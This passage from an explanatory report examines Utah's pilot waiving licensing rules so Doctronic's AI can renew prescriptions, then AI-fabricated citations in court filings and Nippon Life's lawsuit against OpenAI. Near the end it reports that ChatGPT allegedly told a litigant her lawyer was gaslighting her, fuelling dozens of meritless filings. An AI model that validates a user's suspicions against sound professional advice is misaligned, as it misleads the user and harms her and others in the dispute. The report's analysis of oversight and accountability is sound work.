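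Utah law lets the state waive a rule for one company for a limited time, mainly to learn whether the rule should change. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, runs the scheme. The agency that regulates the company's industry must also sign each waiver, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For doctors, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

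### What the state agreed not to enforce

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite its title. The office, the Division and Doctronic signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, with a 12-month term.

The Division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorises a renewal. It also relaxed some rules for telehealth providers, including the duty to create a medical record and make it available to the patient. These waivers cover only renewals, and Doctronic loses them if it breaks the agreement.

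Under another waiver, the Division will not discipline a doctor who works for Doctronic and relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber, as long as the doctor doesn't deal directly with the patient or another health professional. A doctor named on a renewal they never saw therefore doesn't risk their licence over it. On a plain reading, a doctor who phones the patient to check something could lose this protection, which gives doctors an odd incentive not to call.

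The state did not waive anyone's right to sue, so injured patients can still seek any legal remedy from Doctronic. Doctronic must also cover any losses the state suffers because of the pilot. Before the AI discusses a renewal, Doctronic has to tell the patient that they are dealing with an AI and explain how to complain to the office. It must also send the office monthly reports on how many requests the AI accepted and refused, and how often doctors agreed. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

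### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose the patient with heart disease from the opening example has nearly run out of metoprolol, one of several beta blockers on the agreement's list of 192 drugs. A renewal would go as follows.

1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
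3. The software checks Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, for anything more recent. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.
4. The AI interviews the patient on eight topics: the exact drug and dose, the condition it treats, how well it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies, and related symptoms.
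5. The AI either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment plan, so it cannot tell a patient to stop taking a drug. If a patient mentions feeling tired all day, the interview should identify this as a possible side effect, and a doctor would have to decide what to do. The main risk is that the AI renews a drug the patient should no longer be taking or should be taking at a different dose.

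The AI must also escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or suggest the medicine may be causing harm. Patients can ask for a human doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. The software logs every decision, so a court would have a fuller record than the brief notes many doctors keep.

The AI has less information than the patient's own doctor might. Pharmacy records show which medicines a patient collected, but they don't reliably show test results or a specialist's reasons for changing a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) gives the example of a patient on an antidepressant who has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The office conceded that such information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot does.

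The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or see the patient by video first. It recommended a weaker rule, under which Doctronic asks for one or the other and records the reason if the patient declines. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule might exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office also argued that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give a 30-day emergency refill of many drugs without asking the prescriber.

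Doctronic's drug list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the office, drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. That last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the office's own proposals, which called for current laboratory results on file before the AI renewed the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The office has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills.

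### Three phases of review

The signed agreement reduces the role of doctors in stages.

| Phase | Which cases | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 patients | Every decision, after the AI has made it |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

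The office later tightened the requirements for moving from phase one to phase two. Each group of medicines now advances separately, and only after patients have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

The agreement requires doctors to review every decision in phase two, and the office lists no amendment that changes this. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase, and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* also describes a sample of about 10% once advance review ends. For 1,000 renewals, a 10% sample would mean 100 reviews instead of 1,000.

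Even a complete review can come too late in phase two, because the patient may already be taking the drug. The agreement sets no deadline for the review.

The agreement commits Doctronic to measuring how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't specify how much agreement is enough. Utah did set thresholds when it approved a second company, Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

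### The licensing board asks for a suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board, made up mostly of doctors and physician assistants, objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April 2026. The board wrote that it had learned of the agreement only when the system was "already live and available for use" (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board dated the agreement to 6 January, the day the state announced it, but the Division had signed it more than two months earlier.

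The board argued on medical grounds that a doctor who renews a prescription is supposed to reassess the patient, adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without these checks, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override its duty to protect patients, and strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately, pending further discussion.

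The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the Division and the office replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the office had explained it to the board in March. They denied any financial interest in the result.

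The directors reminded the board that its role is advisory. They also objected to how it had acted, noting in a footnote that a public body should agree on such a letter in an open meeting. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

The directors' reply defended phase one better than the later phases. Review of every renewal was a good reason not to stop phase one, but phase one is meant to find out whether that review can end. On the later phases, the directors said the AI's assessment mirrors a doctor's, which is what the pilot was supposed to test. The limit on how many renewals a patient can have before seeing a clinician is a better answer to the worry about outdated treatment.

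Relations then improved. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told Fierce Healthcare that the office and the board had set up a joint working group, and the office now takes new proposals to that group. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a discussion with the board, the office asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals. It also listed changes to the Doctronic pilot, including outside validation of the data, clearer terms on liability and better access to health records.

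The board had no power to stop the pilot, but the office changed the drug list, the health-record rules and the liability terms after the letter. The office might have made some of those changes anyway, but consulting the board in October 2025 would have been easy, and its members raised concerns about particular drugs that the office later addressed. A state that suspends its licensing rules has a strong reason to consult the people who advise on those rules before doing so.

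### Five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months as percentages. The figures below apply those percentages, as reported by Fierce Healthcare, to a hypothetical 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First physician agreed | about 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | about 698 |
| Neither physician agreed | about 22 |
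| AI escalated the case | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | about 193 |
| Physician thought it overly cautious | about 87 |

In 65 cases, the first physician asked for more information instead of approving the renewal the AI had recommended, which is a milder response than calling the renewal unsafe. A second physician reviewed those cases and sided with the AI in about 43 of them. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements submitted by then as worse than a minor-to-moderate risk.

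The 97% figure counts a renewal as approved if either physician approved it. This is generous because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. If another physician had also checked the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, as the first physician did with the original 720, both would have approved only about 596, or 83% of the original total. The true level of support among doctors is probably between 83% and 97%.

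If Utah measured agreement the same way for both companies, neither 91% nor 97% agreement would meet the standard it set for Legion Health. This suggests that Utah should have chosen a pass mark for Doctronic before seeing the results. It doesn't show that Doctronic's AI is worse, since the two companies' patients and drugs may differ.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations. Their employer needed good results to reach the next phase, although nothing published suggests that they skewed their answers. The physicians also seem to have known what the AI had recommended. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* describes physicians reviewing cases after the AI had recommended a renewal, and the agreement likewise has physicians review the AI's decision instead of making their own first.

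Automation bias could therefore have inflated the agreement rate. In trials, it led doctors to make more errors when the AI's suggestions were wrong. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is less reassuring if two reviewers had seen the same AI recommendation, because it could have influenced them in the same direction.

The reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about fainting, or the patient forgot to mention it, even a careful physician would see nothing wrong in the file. To catch the omission, a reviewer would have to call the patient or have access to the health record.

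In its slides, the state calls the AI's caution good, but Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If tuning eliminated the 87 unnecessary escalations, 807 of 1,000 requests would end in a recommended renewal instead of 720. Fewer patients would have to wait for a doctor, but the agreement rates from the first five months would describe an earlier version of the system. The state would need to measure agreement again after any large change.

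### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

A high agreement rate can mean that the AI is good or that the reviewers are not checking. If 36 of the 720 recommended renewals are mistakes, a doctor who catches 30 of them and approves everything else agrees with the AI in 690 cases, or 96%. A doctor who signs everything agrees in all 720. Under Legion's 98% rule, only the second doctor's reviews would let the AI advance from phase one.

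The state could tell the two apart by planting errors. Outside doctors would write fictitious cases in which a renewal is clearly wrong and the file contains enough information to show it. In one, a patient on metoprolol mentions two recent fainting spells and the AI recommends a renewal anyway. In another, the AI never asks whether the patient is pregnant. The state would mix these cases into the reviewers' normal queue and make sure the fictitious prescriptions never reached a pharmacy. Reviewers would know that the queue contained some test cases, but not which ones.

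Half of the reviewers would see each planted case with the AI's recommendation and half without it. If those who saw the recommendation caught fewer errors, the difference would measure how much it had biased them. If both groups caught few errors, the cause would more likely be hurried work or a lack of skill.

The test would not need many cases. If reviewers caught 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The state could then use that rate to estimate how many real errors reviewers miss. For example, if the 22 renewals that neither physician approved were all real mistakes, and reviewers catch 60% of mistakes, there would have been about 37 mistakes, of which 15 were approved. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

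Reviewers who know about the test may also look harder than usual, so the results may overstate how well they normally catch errors. But if the state planted errors permanently, the extra scrutiny would be a benefit, because occasional errors might keep doctors alert, as changes in the automation's reliability did for people in the cockpit experiments.

Utah has arranged other outside checks. A third party tested the system by attacking it and found possible weaknesses, although the office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. Auditors are also meant to examine decision logs and test the limits on what some of the AI systems can do. These checks are useful, but they don't test the doctors, on whom the case for phase one depends.

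### Whose name is on the prescription

The state's account of responsibility has four main parts. Every prescription goes out under a named doctor's licence. Patients keep all their usual legal remedies. Companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. Before enrolling any patients, they must also either hold malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI's clinical risks or set up self-insurance.

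The agreement Doctronic signed in October 2025 did not include the terms on insurance and disclaimers. When the office reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in May, it found a statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also disclaimed any doctor–patient relationship and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Dinsmore puts the charge for a renewal at $4, so a patient renewing one drug every month would pay $24 in six months and could have faced the $200 limit even if they suffered a stroke after a wrong renewal.

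Utah had promised that the pilot would not take away anyone's right to sue, but Doctronic's terms asked patients to give up most of that right. Although a court might have refused to enforce those terms, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause, lifting the limit on damages and removing the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for renewals. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims.

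The rule against broad disclaimers is probably the most useful of the four parts, because it costs little and the others depend on it. Malpractice insurance does little for a patient who has signed away the right to make a claim. Allowing self-insurance is riskier, since a young company that pays claims from its own funds may not have enough. Doctronic had raised more than $65 million by March 2026, which would cover many individual claims but perhaps not a fault that harmed thousands of patients at once.

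The named doctor is the weakest part of the arrangement. The office tells the public that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", but in the agreement the Division promised not to enforce them against a doctor whose only role is to serve as the named prescriber. This promise may not matter much as long as doctors review every renewal, because a doctor who reads and approves a file has done more than that. It will matter for most patients in phase three, when doctors no longer review every renewal.

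Suppose the AI issues 10,000 renewals a month in phase three and ten of them are dangerously wrong. A doctor who reviews a random 10% will see one dangerous renewal a month on average, and will see none in about a third of months. If the doctor reviews only 5%, that rises to about 60% of months. Reviewing a sample can reveal a common fault in the system, but it can't protect a particular patient from a rare one.

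Blaming that doctor for one of the nine errors they never saw would be unfair and would put them in a moral crumple zone. Matthias's point about control applies to the doctor at least as well as to the programmer. A patient who sued would also struggle to say what the doctor had done wrong, because the state had approved the arrangement under which nobody checked that renewal.

However, doctors already answer for some care they don't see. A doctor may write standing instructions for nurses and remain responsible for whether those instructions are sound. The office describes a similar arrangement, in which a doctor approves each refill either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. Holding the doctor responsible is fair if the doctor controls the protocol, can stop the system and sees enough results to know when to stop it. The agreement doesn't explicitly give the named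 prescriber any of these powers.

It would be better to hold the company responsible for each wrong renewal and the doctor for the supervision. The licensing board could then discipline a doctor who ignored a pattern of errors in the sample, but not one who missed an error outside it. This would require Utah to narrow its waiver so that careless supervision could put the doctor's licence at risk.

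Doctronic's publicity may make it harder for the company to deny responsibility. In March 2026 it called itself the first AI system "legally authorized to practice medicine" in the United States and said that it renewed prescriptions autonomously. The following month, the state said that doctors were still approving every renewal. The state also maintains that the agreements don't license AI companies to practise a profession. A patient who sued Doctronic could quote the company's words to argue that a court should hold it to a doctor's standard of care.

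### Patients without a doctor

The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote to the board in June with concerns about the pilot. It urged the board to press for strong safeguards to preserve physician oversight and keep any use of AI consistent with established medical standards. Unlike the board in April, it mainly asked for conditions on the use of AI.

Doctronic responds that close oversight of every renewal also harms patients. The company's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* argues that if a doctor must review every statin renewal for a stable patient, society has accepted the shortage of doctors as permanent. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic noted that all but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least some areas. Patients may wait weeks or months for a first appointment.

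If the patient on metoprolol runs out of tablets while waiting for an appointment, they will stop a beta blocker suddenly, which is the same dangerous mistake that the chatbot's advice caused in the opening example. A renewal within minutes would prevent this.

The national figures are less convincing. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30% of the problem. Other patients forget their tablets or decide not to take them. If friction also accounted for 30% of the deaths, that would be about 37,500 a year. But Pavelle counts being unable to afford the drug as friction, and a $4 renewal doesn't make the drug itself cheaper.

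About three months into the pilot, the office reported that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet because it had planned to measure most benefits in later phases. It had heard of practical advantages, such as service at any hour and in several languages. Pavelle says many patients come back for second and third renewals. This shows that they find the service convenient, but not that they would otherwise have gone without their medication.

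The fairest comparison for the AI's renewals would be with ordinary ones, including those done in a hurry. The office makes the same point, but concedes that precise data on how carefully doctors review ordinary renewals are limited. Utah could collect such data by having the outside reviewers who assess the AI's renewals also assess a sample of ordinary ones. If busy clinics approved as many unsafe renewals as the AI does, the board's objection would be much weaker. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pilot a measured step and its safeguards meaningful.

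### Later pilots and the end of the first term

Utah expanded the programme before it had drawn firm conclusions from Doctronic. Legion Health's AI also renews existing prescriptions, and must pass the patient to a human clinician if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy. In October 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. The health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also joined the state's experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

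One of the three new companies, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its AI issues first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the plan. Adults with acne that isn't severe submit facial images and answer structured questions, and the AI chooses among skin treatments doctors have approved in advance. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample each week. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

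The other two are August AI, which will renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercises and care plans for women. Neither had started by early October.

The office seems to have learned from the first pilot. For companies whose AI diagnoses and treats, it describes a first stage in which two independent doctors approve every prescription, which would avoid the one-sided second review in Doctronic's data. (ASCO AI in Oncology mentions only one doctor for Nolla.) Before review becomes lighter, doctors must agree with the AI at least 95% of the time, and the AI must have caught every case that its rules exclude. A severe injury must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the system to full human review. This rule gives patients some protection that a malpractice claim doesn't, because it can stop a fault before it harms someone else.

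Acne creams are also a sensible place to try initial prescriptions, since a wrong one will rarely do lasting damage. But the 95% rule has the same weakness as Legion's, because reviewers who approve everything will always satisfy it.

Utah's waivers don't cover federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system may be a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that federal law may allow only humans to prescribe. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene in the renewal pilot. If the FDA stays out, Utah and the companies will remain the main judges of whether these systems are safe.

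Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026. It could continue only if the office granted an extension, which can last up to 12 months, and the office does not appear to have announced one. Without an extension, Utah's ordinary licensing rules apply to Doctronic's AI again. The agreement also requires Doctronic to give the office a written report within 30 days of the end date, listing any complaints, lawsuits and injuries to patients.

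## Court filings with citations invented by AI

Utah agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being named on a renewal they never saw. Lawyers who sign court filings have no such protection, so these filings show what happens when a professional is clearly still accountable for an AI's work.

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The other side has an incentive to look for mistakes, and a judge who finds one can punish the lawyer in the same case. Language models sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names, dates and reference numbers. This is the usual mistake, and it is easy to prove because anyone with a legal database can check within minutes whether a decision exists. By contrast, deciding whether a doctor's advice was negligent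 can take expert witnesses and several years.

### From a fine to a suspension

*Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023, made the problem famous. A lawyer whose client was suing an airline filed material generated by ChatGPT, and neither the airline's lawyer nor the judge could find seven of the decisions it cited. When the judge asked for copies, the lawyer went back to ChatGPT for summaries and filed those. The judge found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

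England's High Court set out lawyers' duties more fully in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a homeless man with kidney disease wanted the council to house him. His barrister, Sarah Forey, who was still in training, cited five decisions that did not exist. A judge ordered Forey and the law centre that had hired her to pay the council £2,000 each.

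Forey denied using AI for her research. The High Court reasoned that either she had included the fake decisions deliberately, or she had used AI and her denial was untrue. Both would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The court decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and her supervisors might also be at fault, and referred her to the barristers' regulator. It also referred the solicitor who ran the law centre to the solicitors' regulator, because he had done too little when the council pointed out the problem.

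The law centre's paralegal sent the council a dismissive email, which she at first appeared to have written. Internal emails and notes later showed that she had passed every query to the barrister or her supervisor and had sent what they told her to send. The High Court cleared her completely. Without those records, she might have been blamed for work she had no authority to check.

The second case was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The claimant, Hamad Al-Haroun, had researched the law himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor used the results without checking them. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to decisions that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers. The High Court accepted that neither man had meant to mislead, but it referred the solicitor to his regulator because he, not his client, was responsible for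 checking the citations.

US courts have also imposed penalties heavier than small fines. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court fined the lawyers responsible $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm. Vaquill reports that the judges might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they first corrected the filing. The largest sum in a US case involving a lawyer is about $110,000, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court said that deleting fake decisions but keeping the legal claims they had supported was a cover-up.

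### More than 2,000 cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of such decisions from around the world. It listed 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025), 1,545 by early June 2026 (*Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026. It grew by about four entries a day up to June and about five a day since.

The United States accounts for 1,492 of the entries. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers.

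| Year | US entries involving lawyers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 10 October | 361 |

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, even if the court only issued a warning, so not every entry records a punishment. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

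The increase does not show that lawyers are becoming more careless, because nobody knows how many filings they now write with AI. Suppose lawyers used AI for 100,000 filings in 2025 and 400,000 in 2026, and courts caught invented material in 200 and 450 of them. Cases would have more than doubled, but the share of AI-assisted filings caught would have fallen from 2 in 1,000 to just over 1 in 1,000. If AI use had stayed the same, the share would have more than doubled too. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for fake citations, which would raise the count even if lawyers' behaviour stayed the same.

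*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. But such software makes mistakes, and the studies do not show how many of the flagged filings contained anything false.

The database also misses fakes that nobody noticed. Forey cited the five invented decisions in a document dated August 2024. In October a deputy judge allowed the case to proceed and ordered the council to house the claimant, according to the earlier ruling, *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The judge may not have relied on the fakes, and the claimant had strong medical evidence. The council was ignoring the court's deadlines and did not question the citations until February 2025, after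 a new employee had apparently joined its legal team. If the case had settled before then, probably nobody would ever have noticed the fakes.

A court's safeguards work less well if everyone in the courtroom relies on the same kind of tool. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports that lawyers on both sides of a case had used AI. Judges can make the same mistake. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) describes how a US federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an entire opinion in July 2025 because it contained fabricated quotations and misdescribed earlier rulings.

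Invented testimony is also harder to check than an invented citation, because someone has to read the trial record to catch it. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer over an appeal that contained police testimony made up by ChatGPT.

Most legal work never reaches a court. If a lawyer sends a client an AI-written contract or memo with a wrong deadline, no opposing lawyer is paid to look for errors and no judge reads it. The client may discover the mistake years later or not at all. Lawyers are therefore probably less accountable for their overall use of AI than the court cases suggest.

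### Why sanctions have not stopped it

The programmer Simon Willison hoped in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would deter other lawyers. He later called that hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post on Charlotin's database (Willison, 2025). Professional bodies in England had also issued clear warnings before Forey filed her document, and the High Court concluded that guidance alone was not enough.

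One explanation for unchecked filings is that the usual penalty is small and unlikely. Suppose checking a filing properly takes work worth $900, and an unchecked filing has a one in 200 chance of leading to the median penalty of $3,000. The average penalty would be $15 per unchecked filing. A lawyer who considered only these amounts would never check. Lawyers also have to consider their reputations and licences, so a suspension is probably a better deterrent than a slightly larger fine.

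Charlotin told AFP for *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that some lawyers who file fake citations still win because they were right on the merits. In one ruling AFP describes, the judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, but granted part of what the lawyer had asked for.

Heavier penalties can deter only lawyers who know they are taking a risk. Al-Haroun's solicitor trusted his client's research. Forey suggested that she might have read summaries in search results without realising that AI wrote them, although the High Court saw no evidence that the fake citations came from those summaries. Other lawyers trust products made for their profession. Vaquill estimates that, of the 117 US lawyer entries that name a tool, 30 to 40 name one sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article in which legal research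 tools that look up sources before answering produced false material 17% to 33% of the time. Newer versions may be more accurate, but that could make lawyers more complacent.

Lawyers must answer for their accuracy, and this kind of accountability reduced students' errors in the cockpit experiments. Citations are also easy to check, so the conditions for careful review are about as good as in any profession. The database's 361 entries in about nine months are few compared with the roughly 1.3 million lawyers in the United States. Accountability may be preventing many more errors than it lets through, but the database can't show how many lawyers found a fake citation and deleted it before filing.

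### When there is no lawyer to punish

Al-Haroun relied on incorrect legal research from AI, as hundreds of people without lawyers have done. Because he had a solicitor, the court directed its criticism at the solicitor. Someone who files alone has no lawyer to check the research or take the blame for it. In US federal courts, Rule 11 applies to people who sign their own filings, so they can be fined as well as lose the case.

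Many people who represent themselves in court don't know how to check a citation. In a British tax case from 2023, a woman appealing against a penalty submitted nine fake decisions. She said they came from a friend in a solicitor's office and that it was possible an AI had produced them. She asked how the tribunal could be sure that the tax authority's decisions were real. She did not know that anyone can read judgments for free on public websites.

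In another British tax case, the decisions a man found with AI were genuine but did not support his arguments. The tribunal suggested several precautions, including asking the AI not to answer when it was unsure and to explain the weaknesses in his case. In *Ayinde*, the High Court doubted that these two would make much difference and said the essential safeguard was to check the output against an authoritative source. That is sound advice, but a layperson can confirm that a decision exists much more easily than they can judge whether it supports their argument.

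Some losses from AI legal advice never appear in a court record. A law firm founder warns in Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* (2025) that people may turn down fair settlements because a chatbot overstated the value of their claim, or fail to seek bankruptcy because it omitted a state's more generous rules on keeping a home. She has an obvious interest in people hiring lawyers, but these mistakes are plausible, and the person who makes them has no malpractice insurer to claim against. A New York federal court has also ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026), so an opponent may be able to obtain them. The law usually protects what a client tells a lawyer in confidence.

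Invented citations can harm clients even when they have a lawyer. A New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's AI-generated citations and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge barred a lawyer from representing the clients any further, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. These clients can at least consider suing their lawyers for malpractice.

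Many people who represent themselves can't afford a lawyer, and a chatbot may help them bring a valid claim or answer one on time. Charlotin's database records only the filings that went wrong, so it can't show whether AI leaves these litigants better or worse off overall.

### Nippon Life's case against OpenAI

Bad AI-written filings also impose costs on the opposing party. One such party, Nippon Life, a US insurer with a Japanese parent, sued the developer OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March to recover its costs (Nippon Life, 2026).

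According to the complaint, Graciela Dela Torre sued the insurer after it stopped paying her disability benefits. She settled in January 2024 and gave up any further claim. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her this was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT allegedly said he was. She fired her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case.

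The judge refused in February 2025, ruling that second thoughts were not a valid reason. Dela Torre then added Nippon Life to a separate lawsuit. The insurer counts about 30 more filings from her in the first case and nearly 60 in the second, and says she used ChatGPT to help write them. One filing cited a 2013 federal decision that does not exist.

If this account is right, Dela Torre first got correct advice from her lawyer, then rejected it because of what a chatbot told her. Her lawyer would have been answerable if the advice had been wrong, but that did not make it more persuasive.

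Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It is asking the court to award it about $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages, and to stop OpenAI from helping Dela Torre and from practising law in Illinois.

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss Nippon Life's lawsuit. It argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026), and that Nippon Life should pursue people who misuse ChatGPT (Law360, *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al*, 2026). The case was still pending in October, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

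Like the medical suits, the licensing claim depends on applying an old law to software. Illinois's Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law. In 1917 the state also banned corporations from providing legal services. Kalish calls the 1917 law the obvious fit for OpenAI, but Nippon Life relied on the older one. A ruling for OpenAI on this claim might therefore not settle whether the ban on corporations covers chatbots.

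Illinois courts define legal practice broadly enough to include drafting court papers and advising clients. People may represent themselves, but Kalish says that a friend who had given Dela Torre the same help would clearly have broken the law. It is harder to decide whether a company breaks the law when its software produces the advice.

The other two claims avoid that question but raise one about intent. OpenAI says ChatGPT only predicts suitable words and cannot know about a settlement or intend to break it. Nippon Life replies that OpenAI is responsible for its product, showed intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about the conversations because it monitors them. Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency, since it also praises ChatGPT for improving access to justice. Those positions are less contradictory than they seem, because a book of legal forms can also help people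 without intending anything, although it would not tell a reader that her lawyer was manipulating her.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon Life's claims against OpenAI over the settlement and the filings may survive even if the licensing claim fails. Nippon Life's own account weakens the settlement claim. Four days before she allegedly turned to ChatGPT, Dela Torre had told her lawyer she wanted to reopen the case, so OpenAI can argue that its chatbot helped her do what she had already decided to do. The insurer's argument about the number of filings is stronger, since she could hardly have written so many alone.

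If Nippon Life wins, the insurer will receive the money, and Dela Torre, who lost her lawyers and her motion, will get none of it. Licensing laws are supposed to protect people in her position from bad advice, but this remedy would mainly protect her opponent. An order barring ChatGPT from giving legal help in Illinois would also affect people who use it well and have no other adviser.

Nippon Life says OpenAI changed its terms in October 2025 to prohibit users from seeking tailored legal advice. *Designed to Cross* dismisses this as a disclaimer that shifts blame without changing the system. A better safeguard would be a chatbot that treats a signed settlement and a lawyer's clear warning as strong reasons not to file.

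### What lawyers must now do

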